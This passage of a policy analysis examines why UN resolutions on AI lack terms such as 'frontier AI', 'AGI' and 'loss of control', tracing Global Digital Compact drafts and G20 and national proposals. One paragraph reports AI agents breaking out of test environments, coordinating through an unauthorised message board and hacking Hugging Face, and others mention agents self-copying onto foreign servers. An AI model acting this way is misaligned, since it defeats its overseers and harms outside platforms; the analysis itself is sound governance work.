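A government can endorse "human oversight", set up an appeals desk for refused loans and reasonably claim that it has done what resolution 78/265 encourages. The proposals try to prevent this by adding definitions and measurements. Morse and colleagues wanted the working group to agree on a definition of risk and suggest thresholds for judging capabilities. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed a similar idea in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

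The safety terms can also be read broadly or narrowly. Definitions of loss of control range from one misbehaving model to an irreversible catastrophe, so a resolution that used the phrase without defining it would only shift the argument to what the phrase means. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the same council of former presidents, divides AGI into three stages. At the earliest stage, systems equal or surpass human intelligence "in diverse cognitive tasks". The definition gives no number of tasks and no test, so one delegation could argue that current models already qualify and another that none comes close.

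The term "superintelligence" has become even less useful. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes President Trump telling the Assembly that artificial intelligence is now "officially called super intelligence". The American delegation could therefore read a resolution on the risks of superintelligence as covering the risks of all AI.

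So the vagueness of general words does not mean that specific words would be harder to evade. A threshold would be more useful than a name, because states could agree on when to meet without agreeing on what to call the model. Somebody would still have to set the threshold and measure models against it. The adopted texts cannot show whether governments actually use the general wording to avoid the subject. That evidence would have to come from what delegations say in negotiations and at the Global Dialogue.

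### Danger before release

The Center on International Cooperation recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Because the harm happened during a test, a standard that applied only to products on the market would have come too late to prevent it.

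Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wants governments to intervene much earlier. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to require licences under which companies must guarantee that systems are controllable and safe, "both pre-development and pre-release". He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones. Much of that work takes place inside companies, where customers would not see it.

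The UN's texts, however, also cover systems still in development, so the claim that they reach only finished products is wrong. The life cycle wording in resolution 78/265 covered OpenAI's agents while the company was still testing them. But the resolution makes no firm demand of the people who build such systems. Adding "frontier" to its paragraph on testing would make the request there more specific but not binding. Aguirre himself complains about the lack of enforcement. He welcomes the calls at the UN for pacing and coordination, then asks individual countries for licences, liability and exclusion from their markets.

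The September call also has a gap here. The President of the Republic of Finland's text asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but a company that never releases a model, or does not count internal use as deployment, might argue that it never has to test the model. The testing itself also has to be safe, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) handles this better. It commits its signatories to safety standards "across the model lifecycle" and lists risks from growing autonomy or "model misalignment, including loss of control". The lifecycle phrase makes the declaration broad, and evaluators can use the safety terms to decide what to look for. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with companies that include Anthropic, Microsoft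 and OpenAI, so governments are evidently willing to sign a text containing the missing terms, at least in a group of six.

### How an omission repeats itself

The Oxford proposal shows how strongly earlier wording influences later drafts. Morse and colleagues wanted the working group's definition of risk to include loss of control, but they advised states to keep "opportunities and risks" in the mandate itself, the most prominent position, to match the goals of the two 2024 resolutions and the Global Digital Compact.

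Morse and colleagues also published the paper late, on 2 May 2025, ten weeks after outside submissions closed and ten days before the last reading of the zero draft. The absence of the working group they proposed from the final resolution is therefore weak evidence that states considered and rejected the idea.

Newer texts also repeat existing limits. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft is limited to non-military uses, as were the resolutions of 2024 and 2025. Russia wrote the draft, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The limit began in a resolution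 led by the United States and remains in this draft, which the United States opposed.

Negotiators tend to copy earlier wording, but they can depart from it, as they did in 2025 when they dropped the life cycle wording of the 2024 texts and added "robust" to "human oversight". Repetition also does no harm by itself. If "risks" already covers loss of control, using the word in more resolutions leaves the subject as open to discussion as before. This part of the argument therefore depends on at least one of the others being true.

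The habit that keeps a missing term out is, however, a good reason to act early, because it would also protect a clause on human control once states had adopted it. Supporters would not have to persuade every state. The committee approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. A control clause could pass in the same way, but it would achieve much less if the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had voted against it.

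### Human control and the Manchester Compact

"Human control" has the best prospects of adoption because leaders already use the phrase freely. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying, when he set out his priorities for 2024, that AI "must always be under human control". The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, and neither contains the word "control". The September 2026 call states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Its first signatories included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, so the idea has support well beyond Europe. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

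Britain has since made a proposal of its own. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on one core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Compact would have four guardrails:

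- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's stated reason is that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The warning came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

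None of the four guardrails uses the terms "frontier AI", "AGI" or "loss of control", but the first covers in plain language much of what safety researchers mean by alignment, monitoring and the ability to correct a system. It would also fill a gap in resolution 78/265, whose list of qualities for trustworthy AI leaves out whether people can intervene when a system goes wrong. This is an awkward success for anyone who thinks the missing terms matter, because the most prominent current proposal on control does not use most of them.

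The G20 is far from adopting such terms. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which its members agreed on in September 2026, opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member backed it, including China and Russia. This shows that the group can agree on AI, though so far only on an accord that requires little of companies. There is some precedent for requiring more, since India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact at the G20 summit in November 2025 based on principles such as "effective human oversight" and safety-by-design, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*.

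American opposition is the obvious obstacle. Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein reports, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift "toward global governance". Both objected to international authority over AI, which is different from objecting to human control of it. Washington might therefore accept a short statement of principle, even though it would not accept the institution in the September call. The outcome also matters a good deal to Britain domestically, because Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

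Even a successful Manchester Compact would not be a UN text, so its wording would not yet be agreed language. But the G20 endorsed principles on "trustworthy AI" in 2019, five years before the General Assembly made "safe, secure and trustworthy" its standard phrase. A sentence on human control in the Compact could likewise enter UN texts later.

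## The case for general wording and development priorities

Two views favour the UN's present vocabulary. One is that general words such as "risks" are enough, or work better than technical terms. The other is that UN texts should concentrate on what most member states lack, such as computing power and trained people. Separately, the United States has objected since 2025 to the UN governing AI at all, whatever words the texts use.

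### What "risks" already covers

The simplest defence of the general wording is that a mandate to study the risks of AI already includes loss of control, so the text doesn't need to name it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reads the Panel's mandate this way. When the Panel first met, on 3 March 2026, he described its mandate as "spanning from frontier systems to the impacts already unfolding", according to South Centre (2026), a policy research body run by developing countries. In February he had said that the Panel aims to "make human control a technical reality", according to TheNigeriaLawyer. Resolution 79/325 contains neither "frontier" nor "human control". Guterres recommended the Panel's 40 members, so his reading carries some weight, but it doesn't bind them, and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

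Some advocates of AGI governance read the texts more narrowly. In a briefing sheet on governing AGI, the Millennium Project (2024) asserts that resolution 78/265 addresses only artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems with a limited range of tasks, although the resolution contains no such limit. It says the same of the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to risks "at the frontier". By this standard, adding "frontier" to a UN text would not be enough to make it cover AGI.

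The general wording allows the Panel to study loss of control, as it did in September 2026, but does not require it to. It would count against this wording if a government persuaded the Panel or the Global Dialogue to leave the subject out because no resolution names it, or if several annual reports in a row omitted it while the research grew.

### Technology-neutral drafting

Legal scholars make a more developed case for general wording, though they are writing about statutes rather than UN resolutions. Technology-neutral law regulates what a technology does or causes, without naming a particular technique. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2025 text on regulating AI, explains that legislators don't have to change a broad principle every time somebody invents something. It recommends pairing broad statutes with guidance from regulators, which can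 be specific because it is faster to amend. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly suggests putting the outer boundary in the law and the detailed categories in secondary documents. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general" because old legal categories, such as fraud, mostly still fit.

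*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when rules rely on a technical label. The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents or help a company choose whom to hire. These uses carry different risks and often share only technical properties of the model, such as its size and the computation used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are poor proxies for harm. The resulting rules apply to many uses but require little that is relevant to any particular one. The paper recommends regulating uses and impacts, and using technical proxies sparingly. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche) raises the same concern about the European Union's AI Act, whose computing threshold for large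 models may favour particular technologies and business models without reliably capturing the risk.

The UN's arrangement looks a lot like the one these scholars recommend. The Assembly wrote "opportunities, risks and impacts" into a resolution that is hard to reopen, and the Panel can add details in briefs that it can replace as the technology changes. If a 2025 resolution had defined frontier AI by training computation, it might already need correcting.

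The argument is strongest against "frontier AI", at least when someone defines the term with a number, and weaker against the other two missing terms. AGI describes an ability rather than a technique, so its problem is that people disagree about what it means. "Loss of control" describes an outcome, and Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at impacts. People losing control of a system is an impact whether the system is a language model or something not yet built. A strict believer in technology neutrality could therefore accept "loss of control" in a resolution while rejecting "frontier AI".

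The objection that undefined terms make poor law also applies less to a research mandate. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* says a non-specialist should be able to tell from the text alone what a law covers, which is sensible if a company could be fined for misreading it. A scientific panel faces no such penalty, and if the Assembly asked it to report on AGI, its members could begin by stating how they understood the term.

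*The problem with defining an AGI*, a blog post on how to ban dangerous AI, draws the opposite lesson about law. It argues that banning a catastrophic outcome fails because the ban applies too late, so lawmakers have to identify and ban the precursors. That would require more technical detail, which raises the difficulties that Wang and colleagues describe.

The neutrality principle also has no obvious limit. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, concludes that the principle implies there should be no AI regulation, because the law should address wrongs whatever tool people use to commit them. By that logic, the UN shouldn't have resolutions on AI either. Anyone who defends the existing texts on grounds of neutrality needs to explain why "artificial intelligence" is general enough and "advanced artificial intelligence" is not, especially since resolution 78/265 uses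 both. The comparison with fraud is also incomplete, because fraud requires a person who deceives somebody, but an AI agent might escape its operators without anybody intending it.

The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act around particular uses of AI and called it future-proof. After ChatGPT came out the following year, legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that trying to make regulation future-proof is hopeless because AI develops unpredictably. Despite their doubts about technical labels, Wang and colleagues also think that general-purpose AI needs some policies of its own.

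Perhaps the most useful criticism of general wording comes from Marco Almada's doctoral thesis, as summarised by the European University Institute. Almada treats technology-neutral regulation as a delegation of power, because legislators who write a general rule let somebody else decide what it requires. It then matters who decides and what constrains them. At the UN, those decisions fall mainly to the Panel's members and the diplomats who chair the Dialogue. In Derechos Digitales' *Written Follow-up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three individual experts told the co-facilitators that the zero draft was "too vague and open to discretionary interpretation". They wanted precision about human rights, not about frontier AI, but Almada's account would predict their concern.

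Some texts do name loss of control, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the Paris declaration of November 2026, and experience with them will test the warning about technical labels. The warning will seem exaggerated, at least for that term, if officials can apply these texts for several years without constant amendments. Years of argument between companies and regulators over what counts as loss of control would suggest that the UN's drafters were right to be cautious.

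### Leaving frontier safety to other bodies

Several organisations were already assessing advanced AI before the UN had a panel. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, listed the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the new national safety institutes, various groups of scientists, and the report on advanced AI safety that Britain had launched with 28 countries and the EU. It asked how the UN could work with all of them.

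When the co-facilitators invited comments on the Panel, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) proposed that it "synthesize, distil and collate" the work of bodies such as the OECD and the safety institutes, and do no new research. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, likewise commented that the UN should build on the OECD's work and avoid duplicating it. The ICC asked how the Panel would relate to the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, since two official bodies might reach conflicting conclusions. It also supported non-binding outcomes for the Dialogue, so that participants could compare experience instead of negotiating wording.

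There is a good practical case for leaving technical work on frontier safety to the safety institutes. They employ people who test models, whereas the Panel has 40 part-time members and a mandate limited to existing research. Diplomats from 193 countries are unlikely to settle a dispute about how to measure deception in an AI agent. But neither business submission objects to the terms "frontier AI" or "loss of control", and the ICC kept "capabilities" in its version of the Panel's task. Under the ICC's plan, research on loss of control would reach the UN through the safety institutes. A resolution could name the subject and still leave the technical work to them. This division of labour explains why the UN might do little frontier safety research of its own, but it doesn't explain why UN texts would have to avoid the terms.

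The larger difficulty is the limited membership of the other bodies. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in seven leading initiatives on AI governance. If frontier safety is left to specialist forums, most governments will receive conclusions on questions they had no say in choosing. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Guterres promising that the Panel will let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

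National institutes can also change their priorities when their governments do. The American centre already concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons. If more institutes did the same, a UN panel that only collated other people's work would have less to say about loss of control. ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, suggested that the Panel take account of work at the OECD and the AI safety summits but also develop its own benchmarks for auditing AI systems. The case for leaving frontier safety to others depends on whether the institutes keep publishing on loss of control and whether governments outside their network receive the findings in time to use them.

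### What developing countries ask for

The second view starts from the fact that most UN member states have no company that trains frontier models. When their delegates discuss AI, they mostly ask for access to it. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. It argued that the benefits of AI depend on fair international rules that ensure access and stop divides from widening, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq added that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, but that nobody should take this as giving up its core priorities, above all capacity-building.

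In February 2026 China's representative also urged the Panel's members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Mills reports that in October China published a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation for developing countries.

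Civil society groups are more specific about what is missing. CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, published a call for a public computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a central hub and research centres in many countries. It argues that open models do not free people from the big companies if the models still have to run on those companies' infrastructure. Language is another gap, because a model that passes its safety tests in English could still behave badly in Tamil. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission pointed out at the launch of this network for developing countries that evaluators assess most models with mainly English-language benchmarks, although India alone has 22 official languages.

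The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks states to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but richer ones have more. The forum's reason is that extractive digital business has done long-term damage to developing countries. It also wants protection for indigenous knowledge. The April 2025 letter to the co-facilitators stressed harms that are already occurring and criticised the draft for omitting predictive policing and purported emotion-recognition software. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026), a South Centre policy brief, calls for the Panel and the Dialogue to build on India's February 2026 AI summit, which it presents as a model for including developing countries' priorities.

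The case for putting development priorities first is partly that meeting time is limited. If delegates spend an afternoon of the yearly Dialogue on AGI, they can't spend it on computing access, and a country with unreliable electricity may reasonably prefer to discuss computing access.

### Suspicion of frontier language

Some supporters of the development view also suspect that talk of dangerous frontier systems helps a few countries and companies to set the agenda or keep technology to themselves. They have some grounds, since the best-known definitions of AGI come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build it. US export policy is another reason for suspicion. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Indian summit that a rule of the previous American administration had restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a "supposed second tier" (Kratsios,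 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The Trump administration repealed the rule, but other governments know that a future president could impose a similar one.

When the UN adopted China's own resolution in July 2024, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI and warned that such measures could divide the world's AI standards, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In November 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that supporters of a Russian draft wanted a digital future without the diktat of certain countries and corporations, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Neither diplomat was talking about the terms "frontier AI" or "loss of control". Their complaints could plausibly be linked to the absence of these terms, but that is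 an inference, and both countries' rivalries with Washington would lead them to complain anyway.

The best answer to the development view comes from people in developing countries who want to take part in safety work themselves. Kenya's Philip Thigo called the new safety research network "timely but also late" because developing countries had been shut out of safety discussions, Digital Watch reports. He objected to the exclusion, not to the subject. The Global South Alliance asks for more specific wording in its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), including agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning practices that no government should accept because of the risks to rights and democracy. Fu told reporters in 2024 that countries needed to act to reduce "the dangers and the risks posed by the development of AI", according to Qatar Tribune's *United Nations adopts China-proposed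 resolution on closing gap in AI access*. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa also signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such language serves only rich countries.

Poorer states may also have more to lose from an accident. A government that rents all its computing from abroad cannot switch off a system that goes wrong in a foreign data centre. One clause on loss of control would add little to a resolution and need not displace anything on computing or skills, although it would leave the Panel less time for other subjects.

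Development wording has not guaranteed results either. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries lacked secured resources to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. If several more years of resolutions on capacity-building bring little money or computing power, it will be hard to defend the claim that this wording serves most states. Suspicion of frontier language would gain support if the countries that promote such terms at the UN began citing them to justify new export limits.

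### The United States' objection to the process

The United States led the talks on the Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024. Its position changed under President Trump, but not all at once. In August 2025 it let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, though at the same meeting it called for a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The next month Kratsios told a UN debate that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). The Stimson Center, a security think tank, noted the change of tone and that many other countries in the debate had stressed meaningful human control.

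The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", WTOP reports.

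Better wording would not resolve an objection of this kind. The clearest sign is that the American vote on the two military resolutions changed with the administration, while the subject and the forum stayed the same. The objection also cannot be the reason the terms are missing from the 2024 texts, which states negotiated before Trump returned to office.

Still, the current US administration also dislikes some of the terms. Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. In India he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries. This resembles the Group of 77's case, but the Group wants access through fair international rules, while Kratsios offered American exports, development loans and volunteers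 to help countries install the technology. The American delegation also appealed to neutrality in the November 2026 committee vote, complaining that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies.

The legal scholar Michael Kelly argues in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the administration's policy increases the biggest risk, that AGI will emerge before its developers are ready to contain it. Axios points out that after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond. The administration partly accepts that some dangers need cooperation. In June 2026, State Department official Jacob Helberg described it as "highly skeptical" of supranational governance but said that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world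 harms'* (2026). A small group of allies could act faster than the UN, but it would leave out China and could not reach an AI agent that had copied itself onto servers there.

If the United States voted for a UN text on AI after negotiators changed a few words, that would show that its objection is less about the process than its officials say. It has accepted a light G20 accord, so it does not reject every international text on AI.

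## Which terms were proposed and dropped in the 2024 negotiations

If states had removed "loss of control" from a draft, a delegate could later argue that those states had decided to keep the subject off the UN's agenda. The phrase's absence would be much weaker evidence of what states wanted if nobody had proposed it.

A missing term can have one of four histories:

- The drafters put it in a public draft and later struck it.
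- A delegation proposed it in line edits that it never published.
- Outsiders suggested it, but no state took it up.
- Nobody proposed it.

Comparing drafts can prove only that the drafters removed a term. Outsiders' suggestions are often easy to find, because campaign groups tend to publish their submissions. Delegations usually keep their line edits private, so evidence of those edits comes from leaks or from people who were in the room. To prove that nobody proposed a term, a researcher would need the edits of all 193 states.

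The Global Digital Compact is well documented by UN standards. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, as co-facilitators, produced a zero draft, four revisions and a final proposal between April and September 2024. The United Nations website lists the drafts up to Rev 3 but not Rev 4. On 19 July, three days after the deadline for objections, the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) noted that Rev 3 was still not public. According to Surasky's (2024) blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, outsiders learned its contents from a leak. On 28 August, Alexander (2024) shared an unofficial copy of Rev 4 with a mailing list of internet governance specialists.

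### The Compact's AI wording, draft by draft

The table compares five parts of the Compact. The last column covers Rev 3, Rev 4 and the final text, because these parts did not change after Rev 3.

| | Zero draft (1 April) | Rev 1 (15 May) | Rev 2 (26 June) | Rev 3 (11 July) to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI objective | Govern emerging technologies, including AI, "for humanity" | Strengthen international governance of emerging technologies, including AI | Enhance international governance of AI and emerging technologies | Enhance international governance of AI |
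| Scientific panel's task | Assess risks and opportunities; report every six months; give early warning when necessary; support common methods, definitions and taxonomies | Assess risks and opportunities; issue reports; contribute to methods, definitions, taxonomies and mitigation measures | Assess impacts and risks; report every year; help identify knowledge gaps and emerging challenges | Promote scientific understanding by assessing impacts, risks and opportunities |
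| Human oversight | None | "Effective human oversight" as a principle for digital technologies | The same principle, a mention in the opening, and "robust human oversight of AI systems" | As in Rev 2 |
| Unknown risks | In the AI section: "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown" | In the Compact's opening: "some of which are not yet fully known" | As in Rev 1 | As in Rev 1 |
| Safety wording | AI safety institutes, AI Safety Summits, "AI safety", safety standards, risk management | Officials responsible for AI safety, good practices on AI safety, safety standards, risk management | Safety standards, risk management | Technical standards that "uphold safety" |

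All the drafts also contain the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

### How "AI safety" left the text

The zero draft that the United Nations released on 1 April used much of the vocabulary of the AI safety summits. The yearly dialogue would have included experts from "government AI safety institutes" and, among other things, promoted standards on non-military AI safety that governments had developed through "national AI Safety Summits". Governments were discussing frontier models at those summits and in those institutes, so the draft referred to them indirectly without using the word "frontier". The Panel would have drawn on horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of change, and given "early warning" when necessary.

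Rev 1 came out on 15 May, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). In Rev 1, the co-facilitators removed the early warning, the institutes and the summits. They turned the dialogue into an International Contact Group, a yearly meeting where officials "responsible for AI safety and governance" would share good practices on AI safety. Rev 1 was stronger than the zero draft in one respect, because it would have let the Panel contribute to "mitigation measures" and so advise on how to reduce a risk as well as on how serious it was.

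Six weeks later, in Rev 2, the co-facilitators removed the phrase "AI safety" and replaced the Contact Group with an annual dialogue among member states on AI governance in general. They also cut the Panel's proposed work on methods, definitions and mitigation. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) notes that the same draft changed "scientific consensus" to "scientific understanding". Two weeks after that, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) also dropped horizon scanning, yearly reports, "safety standards" and "risk management".

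The co-facilitators struck this wording, which was the closest the Compact came to addressing frontier AI safety. The deletion does not by itself show that states disliked safety language, because the Compact lost precise commitments on many other subjects over the same months. The zero draft had a target of 10 megabits per second for internet access, another of basic digital skills for 80 percent of people, and a $100 million AI fund. The speed target and the fund's amount are missing from the United Nations text of Rev 2. In Rev 3 the skills target disappeared, and an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options replaced the fund. The description of the UN's role in AI governance also changed, from "central" in the zero draft to "important" in Rev 3.

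Membership may also explain some of the cuts. Many governments had no safety institute and had not attended a summit, and naming the institutes and summits would have given their participants a special place in a dialogue meant for everyone. The switch to "Member States" in Rev 2 fits this explanation. Neither explanation requires hostility to safety work, but the drafts don't rule it out, and they don't identify who asked for each cut.

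Deleting the clause on definitions may have done the most to reduce the chance of terms such as AGI entering later UN texts. These terms are hard to negotiate partly because they have no agreed definition. The zero draft would have required the Panel to support the development of "AI definitions and taxonomies", and later drafters could have cited a definition that came from a UN body. The Panel can still define terms in its own reports, but the Compact no longer requires it to.

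The co-facilitators also changed the wording on whom AI might affect. In the zero draft and Rev 1, states recognised an urgent need to assess AI's potential impact on "all societies and individuals". From Rev 2 onwards, the sentence refers to "sustainable development and the wellbeing and rights of individuals". This still covers a loss of control, since that would damage people's wellbeing, but it no longer explicitly includes harm to a society as a whole. The Rev 2 sentence also contains the phrase "impact, opportunities and risks", which states reordered in the Panel's 2025 mandate.

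### What the drafters added

As "AI safety" was dropped from the Compact, references to "human oversight" increased. The zero draft does not mention human oversight. In Rev 1 the co-facilitators included it in a principle on how people design, develop, deploy and use digital technologies. In Rev 2, in June 2024, they added the need to "ensure human oversight of technology" to the opening and a commitment to "robust human oversight of AI systems" to the AI section. The oversight clause in the 2025 resolution closely follows that commitment, including the word "robust".

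"Human oversight" had an advantage over more ambitious terms because states had accepted it in resolution 78/265 shortly before the zero draft came out. It covers part of what safety researchers mean by control. No public draft contained "loss of control", so it would be wrong to treat "human oversight" as the drafters' substitute for it.

In Rev 1, the co-facilitators moved the sentence on "new risks for humanity" to the opening. In the zero draft, it had been the first sentence of the section on emerging technologies and AI. They also changed the description of the risks from "yet unknown" to "not yet fully known". The idea was therefore already in the first text that Sweden and Zambia put forward. A delegation may have suggested it to them before April, or asked for the move afterwards, but we can't tell from the drafts.

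The move made the sentence more prominent and tied it less closely to AI. Because it is now in the opening, it covers every emerging technology in the Compact. If it had been at the head of the AI section, most readers would have thought of AI as the most likely source of the unknown risks.

The zero draft opened by saying that the "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies harms everyone, which blames how people use a technology or fail to use it. In the replacement sentence, the risks come from "the pace and power" of the technologies themselves. This is closer to how safety researchers think about advanced AI, and the sentence stayed in the text through every later round of talks.

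The limit to civilian uses also came to cover more of the text. In the zero draft, "non-military" applied only to the dialogue's work on AI safety standards. Rev 2 used the phrase "non-military domain" in four places, one of them about AI systems. In Rev 3, the co-facilitators replaced those four with a single limit in the opening that applies to the whole Compact. They also deleted a reference to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A clause on loss of control, had there been one, would also have been limited to civilian uses.

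### Why states reopened the AI paragraphs

According to Surasky, the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that objected when the co-facilitators put Rev 3 under a silence procedure in July. Many of them were on different sides of other disputes, so they probably didn't all object for the same reason. Talks resumed on internet governance, follow-up to the Compact and AI governance (paragraphs 49 to 56).

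Their reasons are harder to establish. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), a blog post from a research group on internet governance, reports that the negotiations moved behind closed doors in July, with only member states taking part. One government official told the specialists' mailing list that it was fair to assume there were objections on most of the issues important to them. Surasky describes a clash between the United States and China over how AI should develop, with the European Union more inclined to restrictions and developing countries wanting to treat AI as a global good. But he does not identify any state that objected to a particular AI paragraph. His account also needs some care because it confuses the American and Chinese resolutions on AI.

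The changes in Rev 4 are better evidence of what the AI dispute was about. Surasky's (2024) comparison shows that they mainly concerned money and the link between the Panel and the Dialogue. In Rev 2, the Panel's reports "would" inform the Dialogue. In Rev 3 its work "could" do so, and in Rev 4 the co-facilitators removed the link. They also asked the Secretary-General more firmly for ways to fund AI capacity-building, but specified that the funding must be voluntary. If a state broke silence in July to get a frontier safety term into the Compact, it did not succeed.

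Rev 4 went under a silence procedure on 27 August, and two days later the co-facilitators announced that it had failed too. Surasky names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as the objectors this time. Their objections touched six AI paragraphs or subparagraphs. One of these commits states to "assess the future directions and implications of AI systems", the closest the Compact comes to addressing models that do not exist yet. That wording survived, and Surasky does not record who objected to it or why.

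The six states also complained that the Compact omitted earlier UN language on technology companies' respect for the laws of the countries where they operate. They also wanted it to mention the prohibition of "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term for sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council. These complaints are the closest thing in the published accounts of the talks to a list of missing terms that states asked for, and they include no frontier safety term. But they come from only six states, most of them under American sanctions, at a late stage of the talks. Those states were not the most likely to propose a clause on loss of control.

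Surasky concluded that the main concerns were political rather than technical and centred on old UN disputes, such as human rights and the role of non-governmental groups. The AI edits fit that conclusion, because similar edits would be familiar in negotiations about almost any new UN body.

After the second failure, the co-facilitators stopped looking for a text that everybody would accept and sent a revised version to the Assembly's president with a letter dated 9 September. Surasky found one change of substance, to a clause on internet shutdowns, and one change of wording, in a clause on child exploitation. In the mailing-list thread started by Alexander (2024), *Latest on GDC*, Justin Fair of the US State Department confirmed that only two paragraphs had changed and added that most delegations did not want to reopen the draft. From then on, a state proposing a new term would have had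 to overcome that reluctance as well as any objection to the term. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) mentions a last-minute Russian amendment to the Pact for the Future, but not to the Compact. The Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact on 22 September.

### Frontier terms in the public drafts

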